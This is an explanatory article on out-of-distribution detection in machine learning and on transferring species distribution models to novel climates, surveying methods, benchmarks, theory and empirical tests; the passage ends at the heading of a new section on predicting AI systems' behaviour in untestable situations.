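p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

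The score is the largest probability the model assigns to any class. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 give a score of 94%, while logits of 2, 1.5 and 1 give a score of 51%.

Softmax exponentiates the logits, so modest differences between them become large differences in probability, and networks are often very confident about inputs unlike their training data. A classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. Its confidence still separated digits from noise fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.90, because it was usually even higher on real digits. For CIFAR-10 images against photographs of scenes, the AUROC was 0.95. Results were worse when the new data resembled the training data. A part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* had an AUROC of 0.80 for tweets but only 0.61 for weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

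A second family of detectors measures how far a new image is from the training data. The last layer before a network's output converts each image into a list of numbers called features. In 2018 Kimin Lee and co-workers proposed averaging the features of each training class and scoring a new image by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest average. Chemists apply the same measure to descriptors they choose themselves, whereas a network learns its features during training.

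### Foreign images with a higher likelihood

The third family dispenses with classes. A generative model estimates a probability density over whole images, and it seems natural to reject an image whose density is low. The idea dates back to at least 1994. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested it with Glow, a network whose density can be calculated exactly. They reported the density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood:

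| Training data | New images from the same dataset | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST digits) |

The foreign images had the higher likelihood in both cases. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values, so a gap of about 1.07 bits per value makes the density of a typical house-number image roughly 2 to the power 3,300 times higher. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way. A Glow model trained on house numbers, however, gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood. A benchmark that tested only that direction would have missed the failure.

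For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues showed that the gap in density between the two datasets depends on their means and variances and on the curvature of the model's density. A bell curve in many dimensions shows how an unfamiliar input can have a high density. If 3,072 independent values each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their joint density is highest where all of them are zero, but nearly every sample lies at a distance of about 55 (the square root of 3,072) from that point. An all-zero input would therefore have the highest density even though the data almost never produce one like it.

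Some researchers responded by testing whether an input is typical, for instance whether its distance from zero is near 55. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the choice of which property to test is arbitrary. If the test used the average of the 3,072 values instead, the all-zero point would look typical.

They also object to likelihood in principle, because whether an input is foreign depends on its density among familiar inputs relative to its density among foreign ones, and a model of the familiar data gives only the first. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign inputs one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct model of the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model wrongly centred on −100 ranks them from lowest to highest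 and detects foreign inputs better, with an AUROC of 0.92. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in the features of a real image classifier, where detection improved steadily as they made the density model less accurate.

Newer generative models have had mixed results. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes detectors based on diffusion models as particularly effective. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion-based detector trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It did reasonably well at detecting photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist but failed badly on close-up photographs of textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately despite never having trained on them.

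### Unusual features and uncertainty are not the same as being foreign

Li and colleagues mainly criticize the first two families, which rely on a classifier trained only on familiar data. Distance methods check whether an input's features are unusual, and confidence methods check whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose. Both can miss the same foreign input, and either can flag a familiar one.

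A classifier's features can fail to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones because training rewards only distinctions between the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network that classified aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. The task didn't require features that separate dogs from cats, and the features of the two groups overlapped almost completely. Detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

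To test how well the features could distinguish familiar from foreign inputs, the researchers trained a separate linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled examples of both. A real detector would not have these labels. Even the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible, though a non-linear oracle might reduce it.

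Irrelevant features can obscure the ones that distinguish foreign inputs. Keeping only the directions in feature space that best separated ImageNet from a given foreign dataset raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs worse, so choosing which directions to keep requires knowing what the foreign inputs will look like.

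Confidence is an unreliable sign of familiarity because a classifier can be unsure about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. Confidence-based scores separated these photographs from the unfamiliar ones in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about photographs of striped textures as about familiar images, and every confidence-based method performed at about chance on them. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar datasets, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar ones. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were unfamiliar, a detector with these error rates would catch about 34 of them and raise 495 false alarms.

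Results for text were similar. BART, a language model, was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its training text came from varied sources, such as fiction and transcribed conversation, and it reached 96% accuracy. At least 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions passed as familiar, as did more than 80% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia. The caption pairs pose the same three-way task, however, so BART may well judge them correctly, in which case the undetected covariate shift does the user no harm. Accepting a dog as a truck is a worse error, because every answer available to the classifier is wrong.

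### Outlier training, ensembles and larger networks

Li and colleagues then tried the usual remedies. The most direct is outlier exposure, in which developers add foreign examples to the training data and train the network to assign equal probability to every class for those examples. This improved detection for most datasets containing new classes, but not for handwritten digits, which looked very different from the foreign examples used in training. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of familiar classes that were taken from other collections or altered by noise and blur.

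Developers can instead add an "anything else" class. In one test, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the network was trained on cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as foreign, since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Another approach is to train several networks and treat their disagreement, or some other estimate of uncertainty about a network's parameters, as a sign of novelty. More training data reduces this uncertainty, even though foreign inputs remain just as foreign. In a test with three classes, detection got worse as the researchers added training data.

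Larger networks and training sets helped. With confidence as the score, 71% to 83% of foreign images went undetected with a small network, ResNet-18, compared with 45% to 56% with the largest, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data. But the oracle's error with DINOv2 was still above 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and real detectors did much worse than the oracle. Some of the gains from larger training sets arose because several of the best networks had first trained on the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn, so they had already seen the supposedly foreign images.

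The experiments are strong evidence against using either kind of score as a general test for foreign inputs. Most results were still better than chance, and some were much better, so the experiments don't show that the scores are useless. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that further training on the familiar data can improve detection for language models.

### When the designer chooses the foreign data

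An out-of-distribution benchmark can mislead if it labels familiar data as foreign. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a detector that had an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned office documents, far worse than guessing. The test treated memos as foreign, but memos had been used both to train the network and to fit the detector. The detector correctly rated them as familiar, which lowered its score. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911.

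This mistake seems to be uncommon in standard benchmarks. A check for its symptoms flagged only one of 24 widely used dataset pairs, and Balachandran expected that pair to be flagged because the two datasets are hard to separate, not because of a leak.

The corrected tests support Li and colleagues on the larger point. Across 19 tests on seven datasets of images, documents and text, a classifier given labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar data reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted to familiar data alone matched it. In one test, the language model RoBERTa was trained on internet newsgroup posts, excluding those about Macintosh hardware. Detectors that then had to recognise the Macintosh posts as foreign scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the classifier with labels scored 0.88. The information needed to separate the two groups was therefore present, but the familiar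 data did not indicate where to find it.

A designer can supply that missing information by fitting the detector to some foreign examples. Researchers usually check the result on other examples from the same foreign dataset, which shows that the detector has not simply memorised individual images. It may still have learned to recognise that one dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much this matters by testing detectors on a foreign dataset that had played no part in the fitting. The table gives average AUROC in percent:

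| What the researchers fitted | ImageNet, usual check | ImageNet, new foreign dataset | CIFAR-100, usual check | CIFAR-100, new foreign dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| A weighting of 13 summary measures | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| A weighting of all the features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the apparent gain from weighting all the features disappeared. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the detector that scored best under the usual check did worse on new foreign data than a formula fitted to no foreign data. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset, a simpler kind of fitting that many researchers use, produced no inflation. The gap also narrowed as Lee and Kang fitted the detectors to more foreign datasets, and it was still narrowing when they had used all the datasets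 they had.

Testing on a withheld dataset is a clear improvement, but a designer chose that dataset as well. Pollsters can state a margin of error because they draw their sample at random from a known population. Benchmark designers didn't draw house numbers, textures and iNaturalist photographs at random from the foreign inputs that a system will meet in use, so a detection rate on them can't be applied to a faulty sensor or an unforeseen kind of object. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) reports that leading detectors do well on complex foreign images but unexpectedly badly on simple ones such as digits, texture patterns and sensor noise. A benchmark of foreign datasets can show that a detector fails and can compare detectors on the kinds of input it includes, but it can't show how often a detector will catch kinds of input that nobody thought to include.

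### What familiar data alone can teach

Theorists have asked whether a better algorithm could detect foreign inputs without training on examples of them. In a simple case, familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and half of all inputs are foreign. The foreign inputs all fall within one of the ten intervals of width 1, such as 3 to 4. Someone who knew which interval could reject everything in it and be wrong only 5% of the time, because a tenth of the familiar inputs fall there too. But any amount of familiar training data would look the same whichever interval it was, so an algorithm couldn't learn from the data which one to reject. Rejecting all inputs or accepting all of them would be wrong half the time.

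Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove general results of this kind in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, comes as close as desired to the best achievable performance for every foreign distribution under consideration. Detection is not learnable if familiar and foreign inputs may overlap and there are no other restrictions. Even when the two do not overlap, detection with standard fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The paper also identifies conditions under which detection is learnable, including some that fit foreign images with clearly different content and style. It concludes that, in practice, nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

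Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. Fang and colleagues required a fixed number of examples to be enough for every case considered. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider a weaker standard, in which the algorithm must eventually succeed but the number of examples it needs may depend on the unknown data. An algorithm can meet this standard if every foreign input is more than a distance τ from every possible familiar one. It accepts any input within τ of a training example and rejects the rest, so it never accepts a foreign input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill in the familiar region. If that region also has a known maximum size, the algorithm meets the stricter standard too. Without the gap, a mere lack of overlap between familiar and foreign inputs is not enough even for the weaker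 standard, which disproves one of Fang and colleagues' conjectures.

This is essentially the chemists' nearest-neighbour rule, with a proof that it works if the gap exists and the user knows how wide it is. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the datasets happen to have such properties. In Li and colleagues' experiment with cats and dogs, there was no gap in the network's features, so the guarantee would not have applied.

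### From novelty to error

A user usually cares less about whether inputs are foreign than about how many predictions will be wrong. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on the error of a classifier that learns in one setting and then works in another. Leaving out a term for the finite size of the samples, it is

error in new setting ≤ error in old setting + d/2 + λ

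The distance d measures how much the old and new inputs differ for the kind of classifier in use. Two such classifiers may disagree at different rates on old and new inputs, and d is twice the largest possible difference between those rates for any pair. Analysts can estimate d without knowing the correct answers in the new setting by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single classifier of this kind could achieve. If the old error is 5%, d is 0.2 and λ is 3%, the new error is at most 18%. But if λ is 70%, the limit is 85%, which is too high to be useful. When a spam filter trained on one group of users is given to someone else, λ is small if everyone agrees about what counts as spam, but large if the new user welcomes messages that the others consider junk. No amount of unlabelled email from the new user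 will reveal this disagreement. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that λ depends on the true labels. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) replaces λ with a term for the difference between the old and new labelling rules, which is easier to interpret but still can't be calculated without labels from the new setting.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that assuming covariate shift, where the correct answer for any given input never changes, does not remove the need for λ, even if d is tiny. In its example, the old inputs are at 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and so on up to 1, and their correct label is always 0. The new inputs are at 0, 0.002, 0.004 and so on, and their correct label is always 1. No input has two different labels, so the assumption holds. The two sets of inputs are so finely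 interleaved that simple classifiers can hardly tell them apart. Yet a cut-off rule that is perfect on the old inputs is wrong on practically all the new ones. The example is artificial, though activity cliffs in chemistry are a milder natural case. The theorem behind the example covers every algorithm that has no labelled examples from the new setting.

Conformal prediction, which the chemists used for their error bars, promises something more direct: a range that contains the true answer with a chosen probability. A simple version works as follows:

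1. Hold back 99 cases from training and record the size of the model's error on each.
2. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 3 units.
3. For a new case, report the model's prediction plus or minus 3 units.

If the new case is the same kind of case as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The error therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the true answer. This guarantee holds however bad the model is, because a bad model gets a wide range. With fewer than nine held-back cases, the only range that guarantees 90% coverage includes every possible answer.

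The phrase "the same kind of case" refers to a condition called exchangeability. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) defines cases as exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) states the guarantee for data that meet this condition. Independent draws from one fixed distribution meet it, but adding a case from a different distribution generally violates it, so the guarantee no longer holds when a user applies the model outside the conditions in which the held-back cases arose. This fits the chemists' experience with their intervals.

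Even for exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average over all cases, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) notes that coverage can be much worse for hard inputs and that, in general, no method can guarantee coverage for each input separately. For example, if 80% of cases are easy and their ranges always contain the truth, while the other 20% are hard and their ranges contain it half the time, average coverage is 90%. If a user later applies the model only to hard cases, the ranges will be wrong half the time.

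## Species models tested in unfamiliar climates

To predict where a species could live in 2100, ecologists usually fit a statistical model relating where it lives now to the present climate, then apply the model to a future climate that may be unlike any in their data. They can't check these predictions yet, but they can fit a model to records from a century ago and compare its predictions with recent surveys, or fit it in one region and test it in another. Unlike most out-of-distribution benchmarks, these tests measure how wrong a model's predictions become in new conditions.

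### From species records to a future map

A species distribution model relates the places where people have found a species to the climate of those places. Building and using one takes four steps:

1. Gather records of where the species is present and, if surveyors noted them, where it is absent. If there are only presences, as with museum specimens, ecologists often use random points from the region for comparison.
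2. Look up the climate at each place. Many studies use 19 standard variables, such as annual rainfall and the highest temperature of the warmest month.
3. Fit a function that turns climate into a probability of finding the species, or a score for how suitable the place is.
4. Replace the present climate with a forecast for 2100 and recalculate the map.

Suppose the fitted function for a plant is

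log(p/(1 − p)) = 2 − 0.125 · (T − 12)²

where p is the probability of finding the plant and T is the mean annual temperature in °C. At a site that warms from 12 to 16 °C, p falls from 88% to 50%. If the records came only from sites between 5 and 15 °C, the second figure depends on the assumed shape of the curve, because no data exist at 16 °C.

A non-analogue climate is a combination of conditions with no counterpart in the data used to fit the model. In *A closer look at novel climates*, Mahony, Cannon and colleagues (2017) compared projections for North America with the observational record. They found that by the end of this century, non-analogue climates would cover 7% of the continent under moderate emissions and 40% under high emissions. Most of that area is along the warm southern margin and in the western Arctic, but non-analogue climates also appear in low-lying places at every latitude.

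### Failures that have nothing to do with new climates

A species' fundamental niche is the full set of conditions in which it could maintain a population without immigration. Its realised niche is the part it occupies, which may be much smaller. Presence records come from the realised niche, as Raes and Aguirre-Gutiérrez (2018) point out in *A Modeling Framework to Estimate and Project Species Distributions*. Hijmans (2006) notes that the requirements a model estimates also depend on which climates exist in the landscape today.

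Competitors can shrink the realised niche. Suppose a shrub tolerates 20 °C, but a faster-growing rival excludes it from everywhere warmer than 15 °C. A model fitted to the shrub's records will put the shrub's upper limit at 15 °C. In a region without the rival, the shrub could live at 18 °C, but the model would wrongly predict its absence. If the original survey included many sites at 18 °C, all without the shrub, then the climate is familiar and only the relation between climate and presence has changed.

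Limited dispersal causes the opposite error. A valley may become suitable for a frog that can't cross the mountains to reach it, so the model wrongly predicts that the frog will live there. Long-lived trees may survive for decades in a place that has become too warm for their seedlings. A map of climatic novelty would show none of these problems.

Invasive species offer some evidence of how often the relation changes. In *Improving the temporal transferability of species distribution models under climate change*, Chen and Li describe a synthesis of 86 studies covering 434 invasive species, most of which occupied similar climates in their native and introduced ranges. But models fitted to the Douglas fir's native range failed to predict where it grows in Europe. A changed relation may not be the only cause, because Europe also has climates that the tree's native range lacks.

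### Measuring how new a climate is

The best-known measure of climatic novelty is the multivariate environmental similarity surface, or MESS. Elith, Kearney and Phillips (2010) introduced it in *The art of modelling range-shifting species* and built it into MaxEnt, a widely used modelling program. *Digital soil mapping including additional point sampling in Posses ecosystem services pilot*, which applies MESS to soils in Brazil, sets out the calculation. For each variable, let f be the percentage of reference sites with a lower value than the new site. The similarity for that variable is

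- 100 · (value − minimum)/(maximum − minimum) if f is 0
- 2f if f is above 0 and no more than 50
- 2(100 − f) if f is between 50 and 100
- 100 · (maximum − value)/(maximum − minimum) if f is 100

where the minimum and maximum are those of the reference sites. The MESS value is the lowest of these similarities, and a negative value means that at least one variable is outside its sampled range.

For example, 20 reference sites might have mean temperatures from 8 to 18 °C and annual rainfall from 400 to 1,400 millimetres, while a new site has a mean temperature of 20 °C and 900 millimetres of rain a year.

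- All 20 reference sites are cooler, so the similarity for temperature is 100 · (18 − 20)/(18 − 8) = −20.
- Eight of the 20 are drier, so f is 40 and the similarity for rainfall is 80.

The MESS value is −20, and temperature is the variable responsible.

MESS checks one variable at a time, so it misses novel combinations of values. Suppose the reference sites are mostly either cool and wet or warm and dry, and a second new site has a temperature of 17.5 °C and 1,350 millimetres of precipitation. If 18 of the 20 reference sites are cooler and 18 are drier, both similarities are 2 · (100 − 90) = 20. The MESS value is therefore positive, even though no reference site is both that warm and that wet.

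Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014) developed a tool called ExDet in *Here be dragons* to detect both kinds of novelty. Outside the sampled ranges it adds up the excesses on all variables, according to a software manual from OSGeo, an organisation for open-source mapping, whereas MESS reports only the worst. Inside the ranges it uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations into account. It divides the squared distance of the new site from the reference average by the largest such value among the reference sites, and a result above 1 indicates a new combination. If temperature and rainfall have a correlation of −0.8 and the second new site is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both, its squared distance is

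(1.5² + 2 · 0.8 · 1.5 · 1.5 + 1.5²)/(1 − 0.8²) = 22.5

If the largest value among the reference sites is 6, the ExDet score is 3.75.

Zurell, Elith and Schröder (2012), in *Predicting to new environments*, take a simpler approach. They divide each variable's range into bins, five by default, and treat a new site as novel if no reference site falls into the same combination of bins. The warm, wet site would be novel because no reference site falls into both the 16 to 18 °C bin and the 1,200 to 1,400 millimetre bin. Two variables give 25 combinations, but six give 15,625, so with many variables most combinations will be empty even near well-sampled conditions. The method also treats a site just inside an empty combination the same as one far from all the data.

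Two newer measures use the distance to the nearest reference site, as some chemists do. Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma's area of applicability, published in 2021, gives more weight to variables that matter more in the fitted model. Its limit is based on the distances between the training sites that ecologists hold back for testing and the remaining training sites. The weighting reduces the influence of irrelevant variables, which chemists have complained about in their own measures. But it also means that two models fitted to the same records can have different areas of applicability. The limit also depends on how ecologists divide the data.

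Shape, published in 2023, doesn't depend on the fitted model. It is calculated as

100 · (Mahalanobis distance to the nearest reference site)/(average distance of reference sites from their centre)

The warm, wet site has a Shape value of 240 if it is 3 units from its nearest neighbour and the average reference site is 1.25 units from the centre. The user chooses the threshold, so this site would be unacceptable at a threshold of 100 but acceptable at 300.

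Shape's developers compared these measures using 760 simulated species and six modelling algorithms. They set predicted suitability to zero wherever a measure rated the climate as too new, then compared the maps with each species' true niche worldwide. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error fell from 0.25 to 0.12. MESS, ExDet and the bins gave similar improvements, the area of applicability did about as well or worse, and Shape did as well or better at some thresholds. The fall in error is less impressive than it looks, because most of the world is unsuitable for most species, so a prediction of zero is usually right. The best Shape threshold was low for species with narrow niches and high for species with broad ones, and ecologists seldom know in advance which kind they have.

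### Truncating, clamping and continuing the curve

A model still has to give some answer for climates beyond its data. In *An evaluation of transferability of ecological niche models*, Qiao, Feng and colleagues (2019) distinguish three strategies. Truncation treats everything outside the sampled conditions as unsuitable. Clamping holds the prediction at its value at the edge of the data. The third strategy is to continue the fitted curve. Suppose the data end at 18 °C, where suitability is 0.6:

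| Strategy | Suitability at 22 °C if the curve was falling by 0.1 per degree | Suitability at 22 °C if it was rising by 0.1 per degree |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate | 0 | 0 |
| Clamp | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Continue | 0.2 | 1.0 |

All three strategies give the same map within the sampled climates. The right choice depends on how the species responds above 18 °C, which the data do not cover. Clamping makes the predicted range far too broad if the data end near the peak of the curve. Continuing a rising curve is risky because most species do best at a middle temperature, and a survey that covers only temperatures below it will show suitability rising throughout.

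Algorithms use different strategies, often without the user choosing one. In Qiao and colleagues' tests, BIOCLIM, an early method that draws a box around the presence records, truncated exactly at the edge of those records. Boosted regression trees, which combine many small decision trees, clamped. Generalised additive models, which fit flexible smooth curves, continued the trend. MaxEnt continued it for some distance and then clamped.

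Zurell and colleagues fitted a generalised additive model and boosted regression trees to records of black grouse in Switzerland. The two models produced similar maps for 2001, but their maps for 2100, under a scenario with 7.7 °C of warming, differed substantially, mainly in places with non-analogue climates. The researchers found the additive model's gradual decline in suitability more plausible for the grouse, but they warned against treating this as general advice about algorithms.

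Elith and colleagues found the same problem with the cane toad, which has been spreading across Australia since people introduced it in 1935. They had no observations from the future, so they used a model of the toad's physiology for comparison. Two versions of MaxEnt, fitted to the same data, gave these results:

| | Standard MaxEnt | MaxEnt with smoother curves |
|---|---|---|
| Score on withheld current records (AUC) | 0.82 | 0.79 |
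| Correlation with the physiological model, current climate | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Correlation with the physiological model, much warmer climate | 0.30 | 0.78 |

AUC, the ecologists' name for AUROC, here measures how well a model separates places with toads from comparison points. Choosing by AUC would have meant picking the standard version, whose predictions for the warmer climate were much further from the physiological model's. Across all 24 models in the study, scores on current records poorly predicted agreement with the physiological model in that climate. The physiological model is also unverified there, so the study is stronger evidence that the models diverge than it is of which one is right.

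Modelers often respond to such disagreement by averaging several models. Elith and colleagues caution that all the models may be wrong in the same way, for instance because none accounts for suitable places the toad hasn't yet reached.

### Simulated species with known niches

With real species, it is hard to tell whether a model fails because of a new climate or a biological cause. Qiao and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing 16 species. Each could live wherever three summary measures of climate, plotted together, fell within a certain sphere, unrestricted by competitors or barriers. The researchers divided Eurasia into six regions with equal shares of each species' habitat, fitted 11 algorithms to one region at a time and tested them on the other five.

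Each map's score was the share of suitable places the model identified correctly, plus the share of unsuitable places it identified correctly, minus 1. A model that gets 90% of the suitable places and 60% of the unsuitable ones right scores 0.5, while guessing scores 0. All the algorithms did well in climates that overlapped with the training region. They did worse on new combinations of familiar climate values and worst on values outside the sampled range. Outside that range, six of the 11 algorithms had almost no skill, while the other five still did better than guessing.

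The algorithms made different kinds of errors. Those that truncated rarely marked an unsuitable place as suitable, but they missed most of the suitable places in new climates. MaxEnt found more of the suitable places there than any other algorithm, but it also wrongly marked more unsuitable ones. It was among the better methods when trained on one region and among the worst when trained on five, because its broad predictions helped only when the data covered little of the niche. A single score can hide the difference between these errors, which matters if missing a future habitat does more harm than protecting the wrong land.

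A model can therefore fail in a new climate even if the species doesn't change. The loss may be larger or smaller than in this experiment for real species, which don't have spherical niches.

### Trees on opposite sides of the American West

*A Test of Species Distribution Model Transferability Across Environmental and Geographic Space* describes a similar test with real trees. The researchers used US Forest Service surveys that recorded both the presence and absence of species at 286,551 plots in the western United States. For each of 108 species, they divided the map into quadrants at the median latitude and longitude of the plots where the species was present. They fitted models in one quadrant and predicted the species' presence in the diagonally opposite one. They used 11 algorithms, ten of which were separate methods and one a combination of those ten.

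Within the training quadrant, every algorithm had an average AUC above 0.7 on withheld plots. In the opposite quadrant, the median for most algorithms was still close to 0.7, but the results varied widely. For many common algorithms, about 30% of the predictions were worse than random, with an AUC below 0.5. The typical error was extreme over-prediction, in which a species with a small range was predicted to occur in most plots.

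Both AUC and the share of correct predictions fell as the climate became less like that of the training quadrant. Greater distance on the ground also reduced AUC, but it had no significant effect on the share of correct predictions. Climatic distance is therefore a better candidate for an axis of validity for these models. No algorithm was significantly better than the others when compared by distance on the ground. Generalised additive models did best overall when compared by climatic distance, but they also deteriorated especially fast as that distance grew.

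The researchers deliberately made the test severe. They fitted models in one corner of a species' range, which leaves out much of the climate the species tolerates, and used only climatic variables and the software's default settings. They note that other ways of dividing the map might have given better results. Opposite quadrants can also differ in fires, soils and competing species, so some of the failures may reflect a change in the relation between species and climate rather than a new climate.

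### Predicting the recent past from older records

Chen and Li tested models of white oak in the eastern United States over about a century. They used tree cores, which show a tree's age, to find 1,765 places where white oaks were already growing between 1895 and 1920. They fitted one MaxEnt model to these places and the climate of the time, and another to places with white oaks between 2000 and 2016. The table gives the AUC on withheld places:

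| Model fitted to | Tested on the 1900s | Tested on 2000–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 1900s | 0.869 | 0.854 |
| 2000–2016 | 0.856 | 0.863 |

The models predicted almost as well when Chen and Li applied them to the other period. But this was an easy test, because the climate had changed little relative to the range of climates the oaks occupied. For the later period, Chen and Li also chose the places nearest to the earlier ones, to reduce the effects of land use and uneven surveying. A map of the old range that ignored climate might have scored well too. The early sample also leaves out places that had since lost their old oaks, because a tree has to survive until someone cores it.

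A model can easily score well when a species' range stays mostly the same. Suppose a species occupies 300 of 1,000 map squares in both periods, 650 squares are empty in both, and 50 change. A prediction of no change would be right for 95% of the squares but miss every change. Models of British species predicted later distributions well because the species had kept most of their ranges, but were poor at predicting where a species would appear or disappear.

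A study of Darwin's frog in Chile and Argentina is more informative because it examines new climates and limited dispersal separately. In *Dispersal and extrapolation on the accuracy of temporal predictions from distribution models*, Uribe-Rivera, Soto-Azat and colleagues (2017) fitted MaxEnt to 28 one-kilometre squares with records from 1950 to 1975. They tested the predictions on surveys from 2000 to 2014, which found the frog in 83 squares and did not find it in 54. The median AUC on these surveys was 0.71, significantly lower than on withheld records from 1950 to 1975.

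The team then simulated how far the frogs could have spread in 40 years. They had no dispersal measurements for this species, so they used the slowest and fastest published rates for other amphibians. The AUC rose to 0.74 with the slow rate and 0.76 with the fast one, though only the second improvement was statistically significant. The forecast changed much more. The suitable area grew by 46% on average without dispersal limits, but the predicted range shrank by 35% or 12%, depending on the rate, when the limits were included. A conservation agency could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the frog's prospects from models with similar test scores.

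New climates had appeared in 39% of the study area, and predictions were significantly less accurate there, with or without dispersal limits. These climates were all new because individual variables had moved outside their old ranges, so the study did not test predictions under new combinations of values within those ranges.

### When a new temperature is easy to predict

Species models don't always become less accurate in unfamiliar temperatures. Allyn, Brodie and colleagues, in *Species distribution model predictability doesn't always decline under novel temperature conditions*, simulated marine species in two real ocean regions, the California Current and the waters off the north-eastern United States. In each region, one species stayed all year and another migrated with the seasons. They gave every species a fixed response to temperature and used observed sea temperatures to determine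 where it would be. They then fitted boosted regression trees to the simulated data from 1985 to 2004 and predicted where each species would be in every month from 2005 to 2020.

Overall, the models became less accurate as temperatures became more novel, and the decline began before the new conditions were clearly distinguishable from the old ones. But accuracy rose when the new temperatures were close to a species' optimum. Clamping may explain part of this, since boosted regression trees hold their last value beyond the range of the training data, which is nearly right if the data end close to the optimum. The same amount of warming beyond the optimum could take the species past its limit while the model still predicted its presence.

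Novelty measures such as MESS can't distinguish these two cases, because they compare climates without including the species' response. Laboratory measurements of the temperatures an animal tolerates could help, as could a physiological model like the one for the cane toad. In the simulation, the researchers knew the response exactly and it never changed, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often it does in real seas.

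### Why a past shift may not stand for a future one

Historical tests include real delays, barriers and competitors, but only for changes that have already happened. The 7.7 °C of warming in the Swiss scenario for 2100 is far greater than any warming in the white oak or frog studies. A model could pass both tests and still fail under greater warming because the tests never reached some limit, such as the highest temperature at which eggs survive.

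The factors that limit a species can also change. In the northern part of white oak's range, the most limiting variable was snowfall in Chen and Li's model for the 1900s and the balance of summer heat and moisture in their later model. Some of this difference may result from how the models were fitted, because the 19 climate variables available overlapped. If the difference is real, a model that correctly described the effect of cold winters a century ago could be of little use for predicting the effect of dry summers in the future.

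Spatial tests can cover larger differences in climate, because a warm region's climate today may resemble a cool region's future climate. They require the relation between climate and a species' presence to be the same in both regions, but soils, competitors and inherited heat tolerance may differ. They also can't test predictions for climates that don't yet exist anywhere on Earth.

Average accuracy can mislead even within one kind of test. Uribe-Rivera and colleagues cite earlier work by Dobrowski and co-workers, who found that models were about as accurate on average in non-analogue climates as in familiar ones, but that accuracy varied much more in the non-analogue climates. A manager responsible for one endangered species can't rely on errors averaging out across many species.

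Older data can widen the range of conditions a model covers. Chen and Li describe research on three tree species that used records from the past 13,000 years. Models fitted to separate thousand-year periods gave different predictions, and each predicted a smaller area of suitable habitat than a model fitted to all the periods together. The trees evidently tolerated a wider range of climates than any single period contained. Pooling the records extends the model's domain to that range, but it adds no evidence about conditions hotter or drier than any the trees experienced in that time.

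## What theory says about predicting AI systems in new situations

Ecologists can check a prediction about a species' range by waiting for the climate to change and then surveying where the species lives. Some of the most important predictions about AI systems can't be checked safely this way, because they concern situations in which a single failure could be irreversible. Theorists have therefore tried to work out how well a system's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour elsewhere, and which variables might show where those predictions stop holding.

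### The situation that nobody can test

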